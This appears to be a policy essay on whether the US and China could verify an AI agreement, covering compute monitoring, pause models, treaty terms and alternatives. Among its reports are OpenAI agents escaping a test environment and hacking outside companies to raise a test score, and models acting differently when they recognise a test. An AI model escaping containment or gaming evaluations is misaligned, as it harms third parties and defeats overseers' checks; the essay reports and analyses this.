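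The biologists of 1975 had a stronger reason to comply, since many of them depended on government grants, and the main American funder soon required grantees to follow its own version of the precautions. AI companies don't depend on a funder like this. Lewis would not let companies negotiate as equals with states, for fear that the talks would become "seminars". But no one can prevent the spread of an open-weight model once it is published, and the decision to publish belongs to a small number of companies, most of them Chinese. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that a process led by Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. Their next conference is planned for April 2027, and its value for preventing a pandemic will depend largely on whether those Chinese developers take part.

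## Could each side check that the other was keeping an agreement?

The United States and China could probably check a limit on very large training runs if each let the other's inspectors into its data centres. They would find it much harder to check limits on research, small training runs or what people do with a model. Most of the technology that would make inspections less intrusive exists only as designs or small experiments.

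Checks need to be fast as well as accurate. The main fear is a breakout, in which one country secretly or suddenly advances beyond what the agreement allows. The other country then has a limited time, called the response window, to notice and react before it loses its position. If that window is six months, a check that finds every violation but takes a year is little use.

### What outsiders can count

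AI chips are the easiest thing to count because production depends on a few companies, mainly TSMC, ASML and three makers of fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory the inspectors could not track. China's own chip factories would have to accept the same rules.

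Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the rest, but that about a million chips might stay unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located the data centres that house about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for the biggest sites.

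Satellites can spot large data centres but can miss small ones. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips researchers often use as a unit, uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records have limits too, because a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine also draws steady power day and night.

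A government might be able to hide a data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. Whether that matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. At typical efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10²⁶ calculations and about eight years to perform 10²⁷. One proposal for the two countries would start requiring tests at roughly 10²⁶. But the proposed agreement to prevent superintelligence would ban training runs above 10²⁴, which 100 H100s in a container could reach in ten months.

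### What is easier to hide

Better algorithms can make a limit on computing power out of date, and research on them is easy to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a ban on large experiments would still slow the research.

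Developers could also hide a large training run by splitting it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND calculation in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, by dividing it into 58 smaller runs. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can scale as frontier models grow. Adapting a finished model is easier still, since it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the original training.

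Nuclear inspectors had better measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model won't help someone make a pathogen. Testers can question the model, but it may behave differently when it recognises a test, and users may later find a way of asking that the testers didn't try.

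### The main proposed checks

Under most proposals, each country would first declare its large data centres and training runs, and inspectors would then check that the list was true and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent ways to check, so a country that evaded one method might still be caught by another.

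Inspections are the most familiar check. Inspectors could count the chips, compare them with factory records and look for undeclared rooms or cables. Ansari rates inspections as possible now, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours directed by a remote auditor as "relatively established". The paper also suggests that enforcing American chip controls would be good practice for a later agreement.

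An inspector who looks at a rack of chips can't see what they are computing, and even a strong right to inspect may go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

Chips could provide evidence of where they are and how much computing they do. Servers at known places could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari thinks this could work soon, and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set it up and run it for several years. A tamper-resistant meter that counted a chip's calculations would be more useful for enforcing a cap. Chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one,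 and about four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. Each country would also have to trust that the chips' designers, who are mostly American, had not left themselves a way to spy on the chips or switch them off.

Sensors outside the chip could work with existing hardware. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests, the only activities the operator had declared. Software learned the pattern of current and raised an alarm when it changed. The software detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among the chip's other work, typically within about three seconds.

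The weak point is the recording of permitted work. An operator who trained a model while inspectors made the recording could cause the software to treat training as permitted and not flag it. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding a minute and a half of training to about 28 minutes of recordings completely hid one kind of disguised training. The experiment also used a small model on one chip, while frontier training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

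Inspectors could use training records to check a declared run afterwards. The developer would save copies of the unfinished model at intervals and record the data used to train it. Inspectors would choose a stretch between two copies, repeat that part of the training and see whether they got the same result. Because the copies are valuable secrets, inspectors would need to use a computer that both countries trusted. Researchers have not yet worked out a version of this method that is both efficient and provably hard to fool.

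In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a related device for the cables that enter and leave a data centre. It would record a short digital fingerprint of all the data passing through, so an operator who later had to hand over the data could not alter it unnoticed. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

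Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them relatively ready. Scher suggests copying an American scheme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But an engineer who exposed a secret government project could go to prison in either country. The agreement would have to make such reports legal, and perhaps offer asylum to the engineer's family, which neither government would find easy to accept.

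| Check | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | Chips at declared sites | Available now | Inspectors can't see what the chips compute |
| Satellites and electricity records | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | Available now | Smaller or disguised sites |
| Chip location | A chip that someone has moved | Soon | Older chips may lack the necessary security |
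| Meters inside chips | Total calculations | Roughly six to eight years | Tampering, and distrust of the designer |
| Sensors outside chips | Training on chips declared for other work | Small experiments | A corrupted recording of permitted work |
| Training records | Whether a declared run happened as described | Research stage | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Available now | Someone has to take the risk |

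### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

Inspectors who check whether a country is complying with an agreement might also learn how to attack that country. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. Countries often refuse because of the risk to their security.

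In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country considers arming and another monitors it. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors must see at least 60 per cent of a country's sites to deter cheating, but could plan a successful attack after seeing 40 per cent. No amount of openness would satisfy both governments, so they would not reach an agreement. If the inspectors could plan an attack only after seeing 80 per cent, an agreement could work by letting them see between 60 and 80 per cent.

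In their clearest case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Limits on large warships succeeded in that period because governments could check them by spying. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

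The largest data centres are few and visible, so checking a limit on the biggest training runs would resemble checking a limit on warships. But data centres hold many secrets in one place. Unlike a missile, an AI model can be copied, and an inspector with enough access might copy its weights, the most valuable thing in the data centre. Inspectors could also learn the layout of the power and cooling systems, which would help an attacker disable the site. Usage records might show how close the race is, and in some models of AI races that knowledge makes a leader less careful.

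By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, openness is riskier for China, because its government conceals more about the economy, the armed forces and internal security. The United States, however, has more valuable models and algorithms to protect, because it is ahead in AI.

This trade-off is a good reason to fund the unfinished technology. A sensor that measures electric current can show that a chip is training a model without showing which one, and a fingerprint discloses little unless an inspector asks for the data behind it. If both countries trusted such tools, each could safely prove more. Until then, the most realistic limit is one that satellites and intelligence agencies can largely check from outside, such as a ceiling on very large sites.

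### How long could a pause last?

Verification may also become harder as an agreement goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that both agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months. Both continue safety research, and companies keep adding chips to serve customers. Gan examines when each country would still choose to comply and to pay for the necessary monitoring.

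The follower starts six months behind. If it cheated while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up. At first, about 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning from the leader's work, but its progress slows as the gap closes and there is less left to learn. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time divided by the original lead is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* is the follower's initial progress from copying divided by its initial progress from its own research. When *u* is about 3.9, the ratio is 2.

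The longer a pause lasts, the faster the country that is behind could catch up, even if it complies during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips to use. The time needed to catch up falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

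Gan then gives each country a payoff for every outcome. Surviving is worth 1. Controlling the technology is worth 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
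|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing its AI, no matter what the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Monitoring can change that if it meets two conditions.

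Monitoring deters cheating if it makes cheating worth no more than complying. A country that discovers a breakout in time restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then also gets 1.0. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. If monitoring would detect a breakout *m* times a month on average, its chance of catching one within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterrence therefore requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, so a shorter window needs more intense monitoring.

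Under the participation condition, the agreement must still be worth joining after each country has paid for monitoring. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each country, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff after paying for enough monitoring | Better than racing, worth 1.0? |
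|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, a catch-up time of 3.45 months would be enough, and voluntary cooperation would last until at least month 31.8. By then the pause would have so little time left that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. At the original monitoring cost, if the leader needed two months to restart its programme, voluntary cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

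### How far to trust those dates

Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. No evidence supports the values for survival and control, and the follower's lag and catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catastrophe in the model means an AI failure or a loss of control, not a terrorist's misuse of AI. The useful result is that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, monitoring has to get faster or cheaper for the pause to last.

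Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium even with affordable monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. So even where the model shows that an agreement is possible, two suspicious governments might not reach one.

A larger assumption is that a temporary lead is decisive. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader stayed paused for all 36 months, the follower would overtake it. But after the pause, the leader's faster research would still make it the first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts, in month 39.6. Cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to disable its rival. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat and the pause could last longer.

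Gan's follower also looks weak compared with China. It does its own research only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow. In a version where the follower relies less on copying, the equivalent figure is about 7 per cent, and cooperation lasts only until month 8. Epoch AI attributes at least 5.5 per cent of the world's AI chips to China, which suggests that month 8 may be the more realistic date, though a count of chips ignores differences in their quality. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement to start at Gan's original monitoring cost.

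The cost of monitoring covers money and staff but not the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that a government might lose secrets. If each government counted that danger too, the agreement would end sooner or never begin. But Gan finds that if the two sides also agreed to match each other's safety research, cooperation would last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because the pause would be safer and more valuable.

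### Expiry dates and the right to leave

The obvious model for exit terms is START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the treaty had a 15-year limit and allowed five-year extensions. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. New START, a later treaty with Russia, had a ten-year term, allowed an extension of up to five years, and required three months' notice to leave. Russia suspended its participation during the extension, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

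Finke recommends a five-year limit on AI training, with a possible two-year extension and withdrawal on four months' notice. The notice period reflects how quickly a country outside the agreement could become a serious competitor, since the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. A new international body would use the five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. None of the treaties Finke examined set out how members would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose.

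Even five years is far longer than any of the periods in Gan's main example. A more cautious agreement could keep START's structure but last one year, with six-month renewals and a stricter detection standard each time. Detecting a breakout within ten months would be soon enough at the start of Gan's pause but too late a year later, because by then the follower would need only 8.61 months to catch up.

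A notice period protects a country only against a rival that leaves openly, and it could delay the country's response to a rival that cheats in secret. If START's six-month notice period applied two years into Gan's pause, a leading government that discovered cheating and then waited out its notice would have fallen behind by the end, because the follower needs only 5.74 months to overtake it. An AI agreement would need a separate clause that lets a country restart at once after a confirmed violation. The two governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as confirmation, or a false alarm from a sensor could end the agreement.

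Expiry dates could also let companies stockpile chips and plan enormous training runs for the day after a limit ended. Finke envisages raising the limit in steps instead, which would make the rush smaller.

### Checks on biological misuse

Checks on compute would reveal almost nothing about someone who used a published model to plan a biological attack. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, far more than an attacker would need to run such a model. Kimpson's sensor classifies answering requests as permitted work, so it would not distinguish a conversation about growing a virus from any other.

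A rule against publishing dangerous weights would be easier to check than a cap on training, because publication is public. Testers from each country could download the other's models on the day of release. They would not have to enter the other country's data centres, so the rule would largely avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The two governments would still have to agree on which test results make a model too dangerous to publish. Testers would also need to remove a model's safeguards first, as an attacker would. The testers would not detect weights that a company shared privately or a thief copied.

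The countries could check some other biological safeguards in a similar way. Testers from each country could put dangerous questions to the other's commercial models, although a company might apply stricter filters to accounts it suspected of belonging to testers. Inspectors could place disguised orders with DNA suppliers to see whether the suppliers' screening caught them.

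## Could an agreement do more harm than good, and what are the alternatives?

A bad agreement could make a catastrophe more likely. If the United States kept it and China secretly broke it, the lead in AI could pass to the country that had taken fewer precautions, and nobody would be safer from a pandemic or a financial collapse. Dodge, a defence scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy (an American think tank), and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, expect roughly this outcome.

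### The case against signing

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies had to obey it. China is also behind in models and chips, so it narrows the gap whenever everyone else slows down.

They add that agreements can spread the technology they cover. President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace plan offered other countries nuclear materials and training for peaceful use, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. Treaties also kept the United States from learning about the weapons they restricted, while a country that cheated went on learning. This second point applies well to AI. If a treaty stopped American companies from building models that are good at hacking, banks could not use such models to find security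 flaws in their own systems, while a country that cheated could still search for those flaws.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather the United States develop AI as fast as possible and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services and expertise needed to keep up. They cite estimates that this control over supplies has a half-life of five to ten years.

Their argument about verification is less consistent. They write that computing time, model weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", but the export controls they recommend are a ceiling on China's computing. To enforce them, officials have to know where chips go and who rents them. Dodge and Hochberg admit that officials often don't know. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking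 such chips through cloud services. If governments can fix these leaks, they can use the same methods to check part of a treaty, at least for chips made outside China. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their article that makes these claims.)

### What is fact and what is judgement

The risk of cheating that the United States should accept depends on how much it would lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States gains 1 point from an agreement both sides keep and loses 4 if China cheats undetected. Signing is then worthwhile only if the chance of undetected cheating is below 20 per cent. If the loss were only a quarter of a point, the limit would be 80 per cent.

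The chance of cheating is a question of fact, even if nobody can measure it well, but how much harm it would do is largely a value judgement. That judgement depends on how bad it would be for the Chinese government to lead in AI, and how much risk of a pandemic is worth running to prevent that. Dodge and Hochberg consider the two countries' goals for the world order "fundamentally at odds", so they judge the harm to be very great.

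The case against an agreement also depends on its terms, and is much stronger for a cap or a pause than for narrow rules on biology. The United States could lose its lead by complying with a cap on training. But if both countries promised to stop their companies' chatbots from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, and China broke the promise, American companies would have lost almost nothing by keeping it.

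There is also little evidence so far to support the fear that China would use talks to slow the United States, which leads in AI. The United States tightened its controls on remote access to chips on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

### How well the two countries have kept their word

The closest precedent for an AI deal is the September 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking, because it involved the same two countries and activity that neither could inspect. The security company FireEye found the next year that Chinese intrusions had dropped sharply, though the decline had begun before the deal. By late 2018, an official at the US National Security Agency said China was well outside the agreement's limits. The agreement seems to have brought, at best, a few years of partial restraint.

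China also bought less than 60 per cent of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021, partly because of the pandemic. It has apparently done better on nuclear testing, which a global network of sensors monitors, and its last acknowledged test was in 1996. In February 2026 a State Department official accused China of a secret test in 2020, but China denied it and the organisation that runs the sensors said it had not detected one.

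The United States seldom cheats on agreements, as Dodge and Hochberg say, but it often withdraws from them. In 2002 it left the treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2018 it left the Iran nuclear deal, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping its main commitments. It also finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, 11 years after its extended deadline. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that an AI agreement would survive the next American presidential election.

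Dodge and Hochberg rely heavily on examples of Soviet cheating. The Soviet Union did violate the ban on biological weapons for decades, when nobody could check. But American satellites spotted an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. The Soviet Union also destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, while American inspectors kept count. This history supports Dodge and Hochberg's case against promises that nobody can verify, but not a case against arms control in general.

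### Is an American lead safer?

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously also want the United States to stay well ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. In June, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). To widen it, Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres to Chinese developers and punish distillation. The government has since acted on the data centres.

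A longer American lead could lower the risk of a pandemic or a financial crisis by giving defenders more time before Chinese developers published similar models. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the security flaws.

Anthropic also thinks a close race would lead companies to skip tests and governments to put off rules. It is particularly worried about Chinese companies. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on whether their models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Unpublished tests may exist, but outsiders can't rely on them.

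The political scientist Jeffrey Ding replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He pointed out that Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the deadline had already moved. Ding's research shows that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change armies and economies. China is also slow to adopt new technology. Its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate.

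Ding's history gives good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would decide the balance of power. It is less reassuring about biological or economic catastrophe, because one group with one capable model may be able to carry out an attack without AI first spreading through a whole economy. Progress since May has also made his scepticism about short deadlines harder to defend.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead is safer, and cites Armstrong and colleagues. But the passage he quotes is about adding teams to a race. In their model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer risks as its lead grows, which supports Anthropic. Ding could have found better support in Stafford and colleagues' work, where a hostile country that is behind may gamble on a system it doesn't understand.

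In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises the same worry and agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He asks how China would react if its rival gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A wider lead could make Taiwan's chip factories more valuable to Beijing. It also wouldn't prevent an accident in an American laboratory or make the AI companies' debts safer.

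Anthropic also wants a lead because it fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI to repress people at home and help other governments do the same. Those fears are well founded, but they don't settle how to weigh the risk of repression against the risk of a pandemic.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one country tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that each country would hold back because it expected this. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured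 destruction.

The sabotage would escalate. A country might begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt the model's training. If that failed, it could attack the data centres or their power supply. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to make these steps clear to one another, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. A dangerous training run can look just like an ordinary one, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake. If a country waited for proof, it might be too late, but acting too soon would mean attacking a commercial product. Sabotage may also only delay the work. Stuxnet, a cyberattack widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

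An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, disputes the nuclear comparison. It argues that nuclear deterrence works because neither side can win. If the first country to build artificial general intelligence gained a lasting advantage, each would have a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other did. This objection depends on the advantage being as large as the essay assumes. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that sabotage is meant to stop any country from gaining that advantage. But a country that expected sabotage might hurry or hide its project, which would make an accident more likely.

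Whatever its value against superintelligence, the threat of attack would not stop a terrorist who had downloaded a published model. *Superintelligence Strategy* deals with terrorists separately, through chip controls, better security for model weights and safeguards in the models. The threat could also make an economic crisis more likely, because each country would prepare attacks on the other's data centres and electricity. An attack would probably make AI shares fall, and it could cut off banks that ran their systems in the same buildings.

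### Restraint at home

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. By that evening, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had about 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google. The signatories wanted governments to have the tools to slow automated AI research if necessary, but they did not call for a slowdown now, as the blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They also wanted an international effort, and one signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, suggested that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

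A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. They hacked at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The damage was small, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That timetable is a guess, but an economic disaster of this kind would not require a terrorist or a hostile government. If it began in an American laboratory, American law could help prevent it.

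In November, Amodei outlined such a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and give independent evaluators the same access as employees. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could also block training or releases, and that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

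These waits could use up much of the American lead. If each one delayed progress by its full length, two 90-day waits would erase a six-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models and Chinese developers who copy American models would also have to wait for new ones. Gan finds that domestic limits can raise global risk. Amodei wants to keep the export controls so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

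Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect large companies from smaller competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the costs are fixed, so big laboratories can absorb them while the many companies adapting small models cannot. A law exempting small models would answer most of this objection, but distillation makes a model's size a poor guide to its danger. Tests of what a model can do would be a better basis for exemptions, though small companies would then need help to pay for them.

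In September, Sacks said he would rather rely on product liability than on government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability lets people sue a company whose product harms them, so it should encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents. But it is poorly suited to a pandemic, because the damage could exceed everything the company owned and investigators might never learn which model had helped the attacker. A Chinese developer that gave its model away might also be beyond the reach of American courts.

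Distrust of Amodei's motives doesn't have to lead to lighter rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. But he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. In late September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress has not passed a law to enforce it.

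The current voluntary reviews select models by their hacking ability, so a law that also required companies to assess biological risks would fill an obvious gap. This may be both the most useful part of Amodei's plan for biology and the least controversial. The law would cover the leading closed models but not the Chinese models that anyone can already download.

### Defence without agreement

Governments can prepare for disasters with or without an agreement. A mask protects its wearer whether a virus escaped from a laboratory or a terrorist made it. In early 2020, the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require up to 3.5 billion. Reusable respirators would be cheaper than disposable ones over a long outbreak and could protect people before a vaccine existed.

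Stockpiled vaccines work only against diseases that planners expected. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but it would not help against a new respiratory virus. The government could also require every company that sells DNA to American customers, including foreign suppliers, to screen its orders, though this would not stop an attacker abroad.

The government could pay people to fix software flaws as well as find them. Mythos has found flaws far faster than maintainers can deal with them, and many maintainers are volunteers. Axios reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said companies may need to slow AI development to give society time to "harden" itself. Users also need to install fixes quickly, because attackers can study the new version of a program to learn what was wrong with the old one. A bank that takes a month to install an update is more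 exposed during that month than it was before the update came out.

Banks also need a way to recover if attackers get in. A central bank can lend to a bank that has run short of cash, but it can't determine who owns what if someone has corrupted the records. Many American banks therefore copy customers' account data every night into a protected vault under Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme set up in 2015. This kind of defence would work equally well against North Korean hackers, criminals and a runaway AI agent.

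If AI companies and their lenders expect the government to rescue them, they have less reason to limit borrowing, and a collapse becomes more likely. In November 2025, after an OpenAI executive suggested government support for the company's financing, Sacks wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. That position is sensible before a crisis but would be hard to maintain if the losses threatened banks. Regulators could make a rescue less necessary by requiring lenders to hold more of their own money against loans for data centres.

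Defence protects against a wider range of causes than any other alternative, but it takes time to build. For a contagious disease, it limits the damage more than it prevents an outbreak. It also gives governments no control over how fast the danger grows.

### When the alternatives would help an agreement

The four alternatives could each make an agreement easier or harder to reach.

| Alternative | How it could get in the way | How it could help |
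|---|---|---|
| An American lead | Tighter chip controls make China more suspicious | Washington could offer access to chips in return for limits |
| Threatened sabotage | Each country needs secret access to the other's data centres | It provides a penalty for a breakout |
| Restraint at home | Washington gives away concessions it could have traded | It produces evaluators and records that could show compliance |
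| Defence | Governments may think they no longer need limits | A breakout does less damage, so imperfect checks are more acceptable |

Chip controls present the hardest choice. Ding warns that tighter controls could undermine cooperation with China, especially if an agreement came to depend on China trusting monitoring devices inside chips. Yet if the United States gave up the controls before talks began, it would have less to offer. Amodei hopes to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls, but he has not resolved the conflict between the two. The United States can use the controls in bargaining only if it is willing to relax them at some point.

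Sabotage conflicts with an agreement more directly, because a country that expects to be sabotaged will let inspectors see less of its data centres. The two governments could try to limit the threat of sabotage to confirmed violations, but neither could be sure that the other's hackers would wait for confirmation.

Restraint at home is easier to combine with diplomacy. If American companies accepted independent evaluators, Washington could show Beijing what it was asking Chinese companies to accept. The evaluators would need to include people China trusted, since METR, Amodei's example, is American. The Toda Peace Institute objects that rules agreed only among democracies would be too narrow, and wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set testing standards.

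Better defences could help even if China cheated. A country whose banks can restore their records overnight has less to fear from a rival's secret advance in hacking. It could accept slower detection of cheating and less intrusive inspections, which would make an agreement possible where the two governments would otherwise refuse to open their data centres.

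## How long might the dangerous period last, and how much risk does it add?

How long the high-risk period lasts depends on how fast dangerous abilities spread and how soon defences or agreed limits are in place. In 2026 such abilities have spread within months. Most defences will take years, and governments have needed from two years to several decades to agree on limits for other dangerous technologies.

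### How quickly open models catch up

American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have followed seven months behind on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap has varied between four and 14 months. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart, Caixin Global (2026) reports. Both findings can be right, because a lead of several months may be worth only a few points on a test where the best models score close to full marks.

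In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was roughly level overall with an American model released six months before it, and level at hacking with one released only four months before it.

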